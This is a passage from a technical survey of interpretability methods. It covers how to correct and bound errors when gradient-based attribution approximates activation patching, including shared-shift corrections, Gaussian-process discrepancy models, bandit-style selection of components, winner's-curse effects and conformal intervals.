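Zhang and colleagues noticed a different regularity, which is that many components' residuals on the same prompt have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had residuals of one sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. Their method estimates a typical residual for the prompt and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. With 256 exact runs per layer, it works as follows:

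1. Rank the neurons by the size of their gradient estimates and divide the ranking into eight equal groups. Patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all. These form the pilot sample.
2. Calculate the median of the 64 residuals.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
4. Use the exact effect for each of the 256 measured neurons, and add the median to the estimates for all the others.

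Unlike the dataset-average corrections described earlier, this needs no measurements from other prompts.

**When the shift pays.** The pilot uses 64 runs that could have checked more of the large estimates. Zhang and colleagues give an exact account of this trade. Let $U$ be the set of unmeasured components, $e_i$ their residuals, and $A(c) = \sum_{i\in U}|e_i - c|$ the total error that remains after a shift of $c$. If $m$ is the true median of the residuals in $U$ and $\hat c$ is the pilot's estimate of it, then the total absolute error falls, relative to verification alone, by

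$$\underbrace{A(0) - A(m)}_{H} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(A(\hat c) - A(m)\big)}_{E} \;-\; C.$$

$H$ is the benefit of the best possible shift, and $E$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a small pilot. $C$ is the extra error that verification alone would have removed by using the pilot's runs to check large estimates.

Suppose seven unmeasured residuals are −1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their absolute values sum to 16. Subtracting the median, 2, from each residual reduces this total error to 8, so $H = 16 - 8 = 8$. If the pilot median is 3 instead, the total error is 9, so $E = 9 - 8 = 1$. If using the pilot's runs to check large estimates would have removed 4 more units of error, the net gain from the pilot is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3.

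The loss $E$ is usually small because a median is easy to estimate. The theorem implies that with 64 pilot measurements, the pilot median has at least a 95% chance of lying between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the residuals. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of components, so 64 measurements estimate the median residual about as well for 25,000 neurons as for 1,000. But if the residuals are widely scattered around their median, those percentiles are far apart, and even the best shift helps little.

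On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the best shift would have removed about 27.4% of the error left after verification alone. Estimating the shift from the pilot reduced that figure by 0.8 percentage points, and losing the checks that the pilot displaced reduced it by another 0.3. Using a pilot reduces the benefit so little because the errors in these layers are spread over thousands of neurons, and a few dozen extra checks can't remove much of them. The loss would be larger in the GPT-2 test mentioned earlier, in which four components accounted for 80% of the error.

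Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of each of three models to get their true effects. They then compared the method with verification alone, giving both the same running time. In the table, error reductions are relative to verification alone, and the remaining error is the summed absolute error divided by the summed absolute effects.

| Model and task | Prompts | Error reduction | Reduction against 64-bit scores | Remaining error |
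|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, indirect object | 100 | 17% | 10% | 0.94% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 100 | 26% | 23% | 1.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B, subject-verb agreement | 100 | 20% | 15% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-14B, indirect object | 52 | 24% | 21% | 1.34% |
| Qwen3-14B, factual | 56 | 12% | 10% | 0.57% |
| Qwen3-14B, subject-verb agreement | 53 | 11% | 4% | 0.58% |
| Qwen3-32B, indirect object | 10 | 17% | 14% | 1.09% |
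| Qwen3-32B, factual | 31 | 18% | 8% | 1.09% |
| Qwen3-32B, subject-verb agreement | 40 | 14% | 8% | 0.66% |

On Gemma, the method beat verification alone on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for every task. The improvement persisted as the number of neurons grew. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same 256 runs to a random 1,024 of Gemma's neurons, the reduction on the indirect-object task was 23%, compared with 17% for the full layer of 14,336. In Qwen3-32B, the exact runs covered only 1% of the 25,600 neurons in each layer.

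The shift can be estimated without a pilot by checking the 256 largest estimates and taking the median of their residuals, but this increased the error in eight of the nine settings. On Gemma, the error was 1.9 times that of verification alone for the indirect-object task and 1.8 times for subject-verb agreement, while the factual task improved slightly. The published comparisons imply that the error rose by a factor of 1.4 to 3.9 on the two Qwen models. Neurons with large estimates tend to have large residuals, so a shift based on them is far too big for a typical neuron.

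Choosing the pilot neurons completely at random worked as well as sampling equally from the eight groups, and a pilot of 16 neurons gave most of the benefit of 64. But when the mean replaced the median, the reduction on Gemma fell from 17% to 5% for the indirect-object task and from 19% to 10% for subject-verb agreement, because a few large residuals can dominate a mean.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a shift that requires no exact runs: they subtracted the median gradient estimate from each unmeasured neuron's estimate. This would work if the typical exact effect were zero and the typical estimate were not. It did no better than verification alone on factual prompts and slightly worse on the other two tasks, so the exact residuals are necessary.

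Part of the shared shift may come from rounding. All the exact effects on a prompt share one clean score, so an error in that score shifts them all by the same amount. This would appear in the pilot as a shared residual. The residuals are small enough for such errors to matter. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the logits for the true effects in 64-bit precision and left the estimates unchanged, the error reduction shrank in all nine settings, as the table shows.

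The reductions returned to between 10% and 25% when the pilot and the other exact runs also used 64-bit logits, so rounding in the final step can't be the main source of the shared shift. But the rest of the network still ran in 32-bit precision, and every neuron would also share a rounding error from an earlier layer of the clean run. Running the whole model in 64-bit precision on a few prompts would settle how much of the shift comes from the network's curvature.

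The gradient estimates were already good in these experiments, so the improvements are small in absolute terms. On 30 Gemma prompts per task, the uncorrected error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects. Verification alone reduced it to 0.9% to 1.7%, and the shift reduced it to 0.7% to 1.2%. The 26% reduction on factual prompts is thus a drop from about 1.7% to 1.2%.

Whether that saves time depends on the accuracy the researcher needs. If an average error of 2% is acceptable, attribution patching alone is enough for all three Gemma tasks. To reach 1% error on the indirect-object task, the shift method took 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone had to check 2,416 neurons and took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, verification alone reached 1% error by checking 32 neurons in 0.4 seconds, so the shift was unnecessary. On factual prompts, the shift method did not reach 1% error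 with 256 runs.

The shift also doesn't improve a list of important neurons. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, because both check the largest estimates exactly. The shift mainly improves the estimates of thousands of small effects that nobody would examine one by one. A researcher might still need accurate estimates of these effects to add them up, since small errors of the same sign accumulate. But for a total, the mean residual of a random pilot is the safer correction, for the reasons given earlier.

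Nobody has shown that a shift works where gradient estimates are poor. For the attention heads with top-five errors above 60%, a shift the size of a typical residual would leave most of the error, so checking those heads directly would be more useful.

### A correction that varies between components

Engineers often use a more flexible correction. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, wanted to predict the output of a slow simulator from a few of its own runs and many runs of a faster version, and they demonstrated the method on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. Their model is

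$$f_{\text{high}}(x) = \rho\, f_{\text{low}}(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $x$ is the list of input settings, $\rho$ is a scale factor, and $\delta$ is a discrepancy function that the researcher has to learn. Peherstorfer and colleagues class methods like this as adaptation, because high-fidelity runs correct the low-fidelity model, whereas a control variate fuses the outputs of both.

Kennedy and O'Hagan describe the unknown functions with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats a function's values as random numbers with a joint normal distribution, and a kernel specifies how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. According to *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a common choice for the discrepancy is the squared-exponential kernel,

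$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The discrepancies at two inputs a distance $\ell$ apart then have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at a distance of $3\ell$. An exact run therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about the discrepancy at nearby inputs but barely reduces it at distant ones.

The model also assumes that $\delta$ is independent of the low-fidelity function. Given the fast simulator's output at $x$, its outputs at other settings add no information about the slow simulator's output at $x$.

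Engineers call this approach co-kriging, after kriging, a geologists' name for interpolation with Gaussian processes. It extends to a chain of simulators, each correcting the one below, and *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets the scale factor vary with the input. The model is still used, for instance in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026).

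*Multifidelity Data Fusion via Gradient-Enhanced Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) describes fitting the model in two steps. The first step fits a Gaussian process to the low-fidelity outputs, and the second fits another to the differences between the high-fidelity outputs and the scaled low-fidelity ones. Patching needs only the second step, because the gradient estimates already provide a low-fidelity output for every component.

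Let $\mathbf r$ be the list of measured differences $\Delta_j - \rho g_j$ and $m$ their overall mean. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured components, and $\mathbf k_i$ the kernel values between component $i$ and each of them. The prediction is

$$\hat\Delta_i = \rho\, g_i + m + \mathbf k_i^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf r - m\mathbf 1).$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.1 and the only measured component has a difference of 0.5. A component whose correlation with it is 0.8 gets a correction of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the correlation is 0.1, the correction is 0.14. A component with no correlation to anything measured gets only the scale factor and the mean $m$. The model also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, but it is only as reliable as the kernel.

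Giannoukou, Marelli and Sudret (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data*, state that a multi-fidelity model can beat one built from high-fidelity data alone only if the discrepancy is simpler to model than the high-fidelity function itself. The requirement for patching is stricter, because the model must also beat the uncorrected gradients, which are already available. This requires the residuals to vary in a pattern that a few hundred measurements can reveal.

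### What could serve as distance between components

A simulator's inputs are quantities such as wind speed or the angle of a wing, and similar settings usually produce similar errors. Components have no such scale. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 5 is no more likely to resemble head 6 than head 11.

A component's layer number gives some information about the error in its gradient estimate. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the reliability scores of heads with large effects were highest in layers 11 to 15, so heads in those layers are more likely to have large relative errors. But the score doesn't give the sign of an error, and the layer number can't distinguish between neurons in the same layer. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is also a poor predictor, for the reasons given earlier.

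A more principled distance comes from what the patch does to the later layers. All the neurons in an MLP block affect the rest of the network through the block's output vector, $h$. If neuron $i$ writes to this vector with weights $w_i$, patching it moves the vector by $u_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,w_i$. For neurons at the same layer and token position, the residual is then

$$e_i = \psi(u_i), \qquad \psi(u) = F(h+u) - F(h) - \nabla F(h)\cdot u,$$

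with the same function $\psi$ for every neuron. Two neurons that move the output in the same way have exactly the same residual, and neurons with similar $u_i$ have similar ones. The two unpatched runs and the network's weights are enough to calculate every $u_i$, so this distance needs no exact measurements. The same argument works for heads in one layer.

The second-order part of $\psi$, $\tfrac12 u^\top H u$, also suggests a kernel. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the block's output. A researcher who knows nothing about $H$ can treat its entries as independent normal variables with mean zero and twice the variance on the diagonal. The covariance between two residuals is then proportional to $(u_i\cdot u_j)^2$, and their correlation is the squared cosine of the angle between the two patches. This correlation is 1 for patches in the same or opposite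 directions, 0.25 for patches 60 degrees apart, and 0 for patches at right angles.

This is difficult because the vectors have many dimensions. In GPT-2 small they have 768, so two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, or 0.0013. If the patches pointed in random directions, 256 measured neurons would together explain only about 0.1% of the variance in another neuron's residual. The Gaussian process would then give nearly every neuron the same correction, and taking a median would be far simpler. The Gaussian process is more likely to help if many neurons write in similar directions, or if the later layers are strongly curved in only a few directions, because differences between patches in the other directions would then hardly matter.

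If the curvature has the same sign in most directions, the residual should grow with the square of the patch size, so the correction could be $\delta_i = c\,\|u_i\|^2$ with one fitted number $c$. This is simpler than a Gaussian process but, unlike a constant shift, would give larger patches larger corrections. A pilot of 64 neurons would be enough to compare it with a constant shift.

A head on one prompt may be most similar to the same head on another prompt. Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts in half and compared each head's errors in the two halves. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.81 across six combinations of model and task. A kernel could use this similarity by taking pairs of component and prompt as its inputs, so that each measurement would help predict the effects of similar components on the same prompt and of the same component on similar prompts. Unlike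 the shift method, this kernel would need exact measurements from earlier prompts.

### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study appears to have applied the Kennedy and O'Hagan model to component effects. Zhang and colleagues compared their shift with verification and with corrections based on derivatives, but not with a Gaussian process. Their general method allows the correction to be a linear regression or a neural network, but they tested only constants. The "GP" in *EAP-GP* (2025) stands for GradPath, a way of choosing the path along which to average gradients, not Gaussian process.

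Two related methods learn to predict the effects of interventions without using gradient estimates as the low-fidelity model. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) removes random sets of 5% or 10% of an image classifier's components and fits a separate linear model for each image to predict the output when other sets are removed. Each linear model needs a coefficient for every component because it shares no information between them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates the effects of removing parts of a language model's input. It trains one function on many examples to predict these effects from attention weights, then applies it to new examples without refitting. This is closer to what a kernel over components would have to do, because it uses measurable features to generalize from one case to another.

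Testing the idea wouldn't require much new patching, because Zhang and colleagues already measured the exact effect of every neuron in the layers they studied. With those effects and the patch vectors $u_i$, a researcher could fit each correction to 256 neurons and test it on the rest. A quicker first check is whether neurons with similar patch vectors have similar residuals. If they don't, this kernel wouldn't improve on a shared shift.

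## Choosing which components to measure exactly

Shifting the estimates by the same amount slightly improves thousands of small ones, but a component with an unusually large error needs its own exact run. However, researchers have to choose which components to patch before they know which estimates are wrong.

### Ranking by gradient estimate

Researchers usually rank components by a quick estimate and patch the highest-ranked ones. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), for example, screens a model's attention heads first and runs activation patching on only 50 of them.

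Verification catches false positives but misses any false negative ranked below the point where patching stops. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 has the seventh-largest effect but only the 27th-largest estimate, so finding the seven largest effects would take at least 27 runs. Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the compute needed to find all the components with the largest effects. That compute depends heavily on the components with the worst estimates, which were a small minority in Pythia-12B.

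Patching some components at random can show how common false negatives are, but it is unlikely to find any particular one. Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons and a researcher patches the 192 with the largest estimates plus 64 random others. The random runs have a 0.5% chance of including any given false negative. If none of the 64 has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than 4.6% of the neurons outside the top 192 do, which could still be about 650 neurons.

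Kramár and colleagues patch a random subset of components together in each run, then compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. Every run therefore provides evidence about every component, although the comparison can be biased if components interact. They used this method to put an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among components outside AtP*'s top 1,024. Over a set of many prompts, this took much less compute than patching 1,024 components on each prompt.

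### Size for selection, sign for correction

Ranking components by their average residual can pick the wrong one to patch. Suppose head A's residual is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, while head B's is always 0.4. A correction learned from earlier prompts removes B's error completely, so patching B would gain nothing. A's average residual is zero, so the correction doesn't change its estimate, which stays wrong by 1 on every prompt. The exact run should therefore go to A, even though B has the larger average residual.

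Zhang and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If $c_i$ is the correction for component $i$, the best components to patch are those with the largest expected remaining error,

$$r_i = \mathbb{E}\,|e_i - c_i|.$$

Correcting an estimate requires the sign of its residual, but choosing which components to measure requires only the size of the error that remains after correction. The scores used for this choice can be approximate. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of $r_i$, choosing the $B$ highest scores leaves at most $2B\epsilon$ more expected error than the ideal choice. Each wrong choice adds at most $2\epsilon$, when the chosen component's score is too high by $\epsilon$ and the score of the component it replaced is too low by $\epsilon$. With 16 runs and scores accurate to 0.01, the extra expected error is at most 0.32.

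Verification alone uses the size of the gradient estimate as a stand-in for the size of the error. This works when components with large estimates also have large errors, but it fails for saturated components, whose estimates can be small even when their errors are large.

The reliability score could also guide this choice. Zhang and Wang used it to decide which GPT-2 heads should receive a curvature correction on the indirect-object task, and they got 97% of the full benefit for 28% of the compute. But the score predicts relative error, and a researcher who wants to reduce total error needs the absolute error, which can be predicted by multiplying the score by the size of the estimate. An estimate of 0.01 with a score of 2 has a predicted error of 0.02, whereas an estimate of 2 with a score of 0.1 has a predicted error of 0.2. As with the curvature correction, the score saves compute here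 only if it comes from probes shared by many components.

### Learning from earlier prompts where errors are large

Zhang and colleagues tested whether exact measurements on some prompts could show which heads to patch on later ones. They used the 1,600 calibration measurements per model and task described earlier to fit a score for the likely size of each error,

$$s_{pi} = e^{b_i}\,|g_{pi}|^{a}.$$

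The exponent $a$ is the same for all heads, while $b_i$ is higher for a head whose errors are regularly larger than expected from its estimates. To limit the influence of chance, the fit pulls each $b_i$ towards the overall average, moving it halfway if the head has five measurements. A second version fits its scores to curvature probes instead of exact residuals. In both versions, the scores only determine which heads to patch, and the estimates for unpatched heads stay uncorrected.

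The table shows the change in error on individual prompts, relative to verification alone, when researchers patch 16 or 128 heads per prompt. Negative numbers are improvements. The comparison assumes that researchers analyze 10,000 prompts, and verification alone gets extra exact runs to match the compute used for calibration.

| Model and task | Exact calibration, 16 heads | Exact calibration, 128 heads | Probes, 16 heads | Probes, 128 heads |
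|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, indirect object | −12% | −7% | −17% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | +29% | −12% | +39% | −15% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | +20% | −2% | +17% | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | +18% | +2% | +5% | −35% |
| Qwen3-8B, subject-verb agreement | −3% | −4% | −2% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject-verb agreement | −2% | −3% | −1% | −19% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that, on factual prompts, the heads with the largest estimates already include those with the largest errors, so with only 16 runs a learned ranking adds little and can easily do worse than choosing heads by their estimates. This is surprising at first because the errors recur reliably from one factual prompt to the next.

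Exact calibration also can't find a head whose gradient estimate is always near zero. It measured only heads with large estimates on the calibration prompts, and unmeasured heads get the average value of $b$, so their ranking depends on their gradient estimates alone. Probes cover every head, which may be why they do better with 128 runs.

Learned selection is worthwhile only in long analyses. With 16 heads per prompt, the projected break-even point was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts in the settings where learning helped at all. With 128 heads, it was between 900 and 15,500. For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, 108 of 120 comparisons significantly favoured verification alone and none favoured learning, although 24 of the 120 tested random selection, which would not be expected to win. All these figures are projections from 100 test prompts. With a few hundred prompts, it is better to verify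 the largest estimates and spend any remaining effort checking for false negatives.

### Finding the top components as a bandit problem

A researcher who only wants a list of the ten most important heads needs accuracy mainly near the cut-off. Statisticians study this kind of search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each option is an arm and each measurement of an arm is noisy. The goal of best-arm identification is to find the arm with the highest average using as few measurements as possible. For patching, the arms are components, and one measurement is an exact run on a randomly chosen prompt.

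*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used a bandit method to find the 100 most important of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier. It measured importance by the Shapley value, a filter's average contribution when added to a random subset of the others. The method keeps a confidence interval for each filter, takes new samples only for filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value, and stops when no such filters remain. On a smaller network, it needed about a tenth as many samples as sampling every filter equally. Removing the top 20 filters from Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling rule.

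The method makes no use of gradients, so every filter starts as a candidate. Multi-fidelity bandits add a cheap, biased measurement. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit*, give the example of testing an advert for a few minutes instead of an hour. They assume that each arm's cheap average lies within a known distance $\zeta$ of its exact average. In the notation for patching, and considering only positive effects for simplicity, the upper bound on component $i$'s average effect is

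$$U_i = \min\left\{\bar g_i + w_i + \zeta,\;\; \bar\Delta_i + v_i\right\},$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are margins for sampling error in the gradient mean and the exact mean. At each step, their algorithm measures the arm with the highest upper bound. It uses the cheap measurement until the margin $w_i$ falls below a threshold and then switches to the exact one. Further cheap measurements would shrink $w_i$ but not $\zeta$.

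With patching, the researcher computes gradients for all components together, so there is no need to choose which ones to estimate. The researcher only needs a rule for eliminating components. Suppose exact runs show that the tenth-largest effect is at least 0.9. If $\zeta$ is 0.2, the researcher can discard every component with a gradient average below 0.7, minus a small margin for sampling error. If $\zeta$ is 0.9, the researcher can't use the gradients to eliminate any component with a positive estimate.

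*Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much compute it takes to rule out an arm. This depends on the gap that remains after allowing for bias, which is the best arm's exact average minus $(\bar g_i + \zeta)$. If the gap is positive, the compute needed is proportional to the compute per measurement divided by the square of the gap. Suppose the best effect is 1.0 and a component has an exact average of 0.3 and a gradient average of 0.4, with $\zeta = 0.2$. The gap is 0.7 for exact runs and 0.4 for gradients. If a gradient takes 0.4% of the compute of an exact run and is equally noisy, ruling out the component with gradients takes about 80 times less compute, despite the smaller gap. If $\zeta$ is 0.6 or more, gradients can't rule it out.

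*Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Degenne and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter lower bound on the compute required and gives an algorithm whose compute approaches that bound as the permitted risk of error goes to zero. The paper still assumes that the researcher knows the largest possible bias.

This assumption is hard to satisfy for patching, because $\zeta$ has to cover the component with the worst estimate. GPT-2's head 11 in layer 4 has a residual of 0.765 − 0.174 = 0.591. If no other head had a larger residual, a researcher looking for the seven largest effects could discard every head with an estimate below 0.174 and patch only 27 of the 144. However, confirming that bound would require measuring the discarded heads too.

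*Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed error bound $\zeta$ with one that shrinks as a researcher makes more approximate measurements. This could describe a language model that grades answers and becomes more accurate with calibration. When the older algorithm would switch to exact measurements, the new one first calculates whether a few more approximate ones would shrink the bound enough to be worthwhile. Together, these extra measurements can use no more of the budget than a single exact one.

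In one test, the algorithm chose between four prompts for a classification task. Its regret, the total shortfall compared with always using the best prompt, weighted by the cost of each measurement, averaged 4,023. Without the additional cheap measurements, the algorithm's regret was 5,201, and two older methods had 5,083 and 5,359. The test used a simulated grader that improved according to a formula, and it gave a valid bound on the grader's bias to the methods that needed one.

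Gradient estimates don't improve in this way, since repeating one on the same prompt gives the same number. The multi-step curvature correction does improve with each step, but its steps take more compute than patching the component. A surrogate fitted to a growing set of exact measurements is a closer match, though the researcher would again need a bound on its error.

### Searching without a known bound

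The alternative is to estimate each component's bias from exact measurements during the search. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for companies choosing between customer-service systems. A language model scores every case, and human experts check some of them.

They first prove that the automatic scores alone can't identify the best system if their bias differs between systems and has no known limit. Two situations can produce identical scores but have different best systems, so any method must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Expert checks don't solve this if the researcher chooses cases by score and simply averages the results, because of the selection bias described earlier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a similar failure in experiments on top-$k$ lists. Methods that ignored a language-model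 judge's bias settled on a wrong list, and more comparisons did not help.

Ao and colleagues use the weighted residual correction described earlier for average effects, with expert checks in place of exact runs. At each step, the algorithm takes new cases for the system with the highest estimate (the leader) and for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when the leader's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound. For a top-ten list of components, the corresponding pair would be the listed component with the lowest lower bound and the unlisted one with the highest upper bound.

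The best probability for checking a case is proportional to the root mean square of the residual in similar cases. The root mean square ignores sign, so residuals that are always +1 get as many checks as residuals that alternate between +1 and −1. Subtracting an estimate of the average residual first would avoid using checks on the constant part.

On a task of classifying support tickets, the algorithm chose the right model in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of expert checks by 90%. In simulations, concentrating checks where residuals were large roughly halved the total cost compared with checking at a uniform rate. The method should transfer to patching, where the researcher chooses which prompts to measure. But its intervals require scores between 0 and 1, which is an obstacle because a logit difference has no fixed range.

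### Why the winners look too large

The top estimates tend to be too high because a positive error makes a component more likely to reach the top. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that an ordinary confidence interval for the largest of several noisy estimates contains the true value less often than its stated level. If ten components have equal effects and independent, normally distributed errors, a 95% interval around the largest estimate contains that component's true effect 78% of the time. With 100 components, the figure is 8%. The problem is much smaller when the top component is well ahead of the others.

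Gradient estimates can overstate the effects of the top-ranked components for two reasons. Some components have gradients that exaggerate their effects, and some happen to have larger effects on the chosen prompts than on others. Patching the top-ranked components on the same prompts removes the first source of error but not the second. That is enough for a claim about only those prompts, but a claim about a wider population of prompts requires testing on new ones.

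*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with the other. This removes the bias, but each step uses less data, so the interval is wider and the choice may be worse. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

Patching avoids most of this trade-off when new prompts are easy to generate. Measuring 1,000 heads on 200 prompts takes 200,000 runs. Measuring the top ten again on 1,000 new prompts adds 10,000 runs, or 5%. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, the new averages have a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.035 in the first round.

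*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for estimates of what happens inside models, follows this approach. It ranked 784 attention heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of the prompt. On one set of prompts, it replaced the outputs of the top 32 heads with average values, one head at a time, and used the results to select eight heads. On 256 separate prompts, intervening on the eight together lowered the model's score much more than intervening on similar heads from the same layers. This confirms that the group matters, but it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of each head's effect.

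The second round has to use exact measurements. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which estimates from a fitted model remain far too optimistic even after the data are split. Gradients carry a similar risk, because the error in a head's gradient estimate tends to recur from prompt to prompt. If a head ranked at the top because its gradient exaggerates its effect, the gradient will probably exaggerate it on fresh prompts too.

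## Error bounds and how to check them

An estimate of a component's effect is more useful with an interval that shows how far off it could be. The coverage of an interval procedure is how often its intervals contain the true value, and a 95% procedure is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Averages over prompts, single effects and missed components each need a different procedure, because the unmeasured quantities are different in each case.

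### An interval for an average effect

The control-variate estimate $\hat\mu$ takes the exact average on $n$ random prompts and adjusts it using gradients on all $N$. If the claim covers the wider population that the $N$ prompts came from, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\left(\frac1n-\frac1N\right)s_e^2+\frac{s^2}{N}},$$

where $s_e$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta_p - \beta g_p$ across prompts and $s$ is that of the exact effects. The $s^2/N$ term drops out if the claim covers only the $N$ prompts. For the head whose corrected average was −1.02, with 200 exact runs, 10,000 gradient prompts, $s = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from −1.05 to −0.99.

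The formula assumes that $\hat\mu$ is normally distributed around the true average. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a nearly identical interval reaches its stated coverage as both sample sizes grow without limit, but we can infer little from this about its coverage with 20 exact runs.

Rare, large residuals cause the most trouble. Suppose a head's gradient estimate is exact on 99% of prompts and off by 10 on the rest, so the average residual is 0.1. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing all the bad ones. If it does, and the coefficient is 1, the interval for the $N$ prompts shrinks to a single, wrong point, and the researcher can't detect the error from the 100 measurements.

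Fitting the coefficient to the same exact runs also makes the interval too narrow. For normal data and unlimited gradients, the usual standard error is about 12% too small with 10 exact runs, but only 0.5% too small with 200. Cross-fitting removes most of this problem. Each measured prompt contributes the value

$$\Delta_p - \beta_{\text{other half}}\,(g_p - \bar g_N).$$

The mean of these values estimates the average over the $N$ prompts, and its standard error is approximately their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. With few measurements, it is also sensible to replace 1.96 with a value from the $t$ distribution, which is 2.26 for 10 measurements. Neither change helps when the sample contains none of the prompts with large residuals.

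### An interval for one unmeasured effect

For a single component on a single prompt, the researcher can use split conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. Applied to patching, it has three steps:

1. Choose 99 components at random, patch them, and calculate the absolute value of each residual.
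2. Sort the 99 values and take the 95th smallest. Call it $q$.
3. For any other component, report the interval $g_i \pm q$.

If another component is also chosen at random, its residual is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the combined residuals, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case, the interval contains the true effect. For $n$ measurements and an error rate $\alpha$, the general rule is to use the residual ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 measurements.

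The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples. One sample of 99 measurements might give 92% coverage and another 98%. The standard deviation of the coverage across samples is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 measurements and 0.7 with 999.

What the interval guarantees depends on how the researcher draws the sample. If the 99 measurements are of random neurons on one prompt, the guarantee applies to a random neuron on that prompt. If they are of random neuron-prompt pairs, 99 exact runs are enough for a whole dataset, but the guarantee then applies to a random pair, and coverage on an unusual prompt could be much lower.

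This method can provide intervals for the shared-shift correction of Zhang and colleagues, which adds the median residual of 64 pilot neurons to every unmeasured estimate. The shift and the interval need separate residuals, so the researcher can fit the shift on 32 of the pilot neurons and calibrate the interval on the other 32. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, because pilots of 32 and 64 neurons reduced the error about equally on Gemma-2-9B. If the half-width of the interval is the largest distance between the shift and the 32 calibration residuals, coverage is 97%. If it is the 30th smallest distance, coverage is 91%.

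### Intervals for components that look important

Conformal intervals can fail for the components researchers care about most. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, 95% coverage allows about 717 effects to fall outside their intervals, and these could include every large effect. Large residuals tend to occur where estimates are large, so the misses are unlikely to be spread evenly.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe a drug-discovery dataset where the nominal error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the predictions that a compound would be active were wrong. The calibration compounds were typical of the whole dataset, not of the compounds that looked promising.

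Their remedy is to calibrate each selected unit using only the calibration units that the selection rule would also have chosen if they had been in its place. Conditional on the selection, the unit is interchangeable with these, so the usual ranking argument works again. The selection rule can be complicated, as long as it doesn't depend on the order of the calibration units.

The shift method verifies only the largest estimates, so to get valid intervals for the remaining neurons, the researcher should discard any pilot neuron whose estimate is large enough that the method would have verified it. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, this usually removes only one or two of the 64 pilot neurons, but they may well have the largest residuals, so the intervals can become much narrower.

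The remedy is less practical for the ten largest estimates in a layer. A random sample of 99 neurons has about a 7% chance of including any of them, so it usually provides no residuals for calibration. Patching all ten takes fewer runs than calibrating an interval. In a long analysis, a researcher could instead patch the top-ranked head on each of 99 random prompts, then use the residuals to calibrate intervals for the top-ranked head on each of thousands of later prompts.

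A fixed width $q$ is too wide for components with small errors and too narrow for those with large ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version that scales the width by a rough prediction of each component's error, $u_i$. The researcher calculates $|e_i|/u_i$ for the calibration components, sets $q$ to the appropriate ranked value of these ratios, as before, and reports $g_i \pm q\,u_i$.

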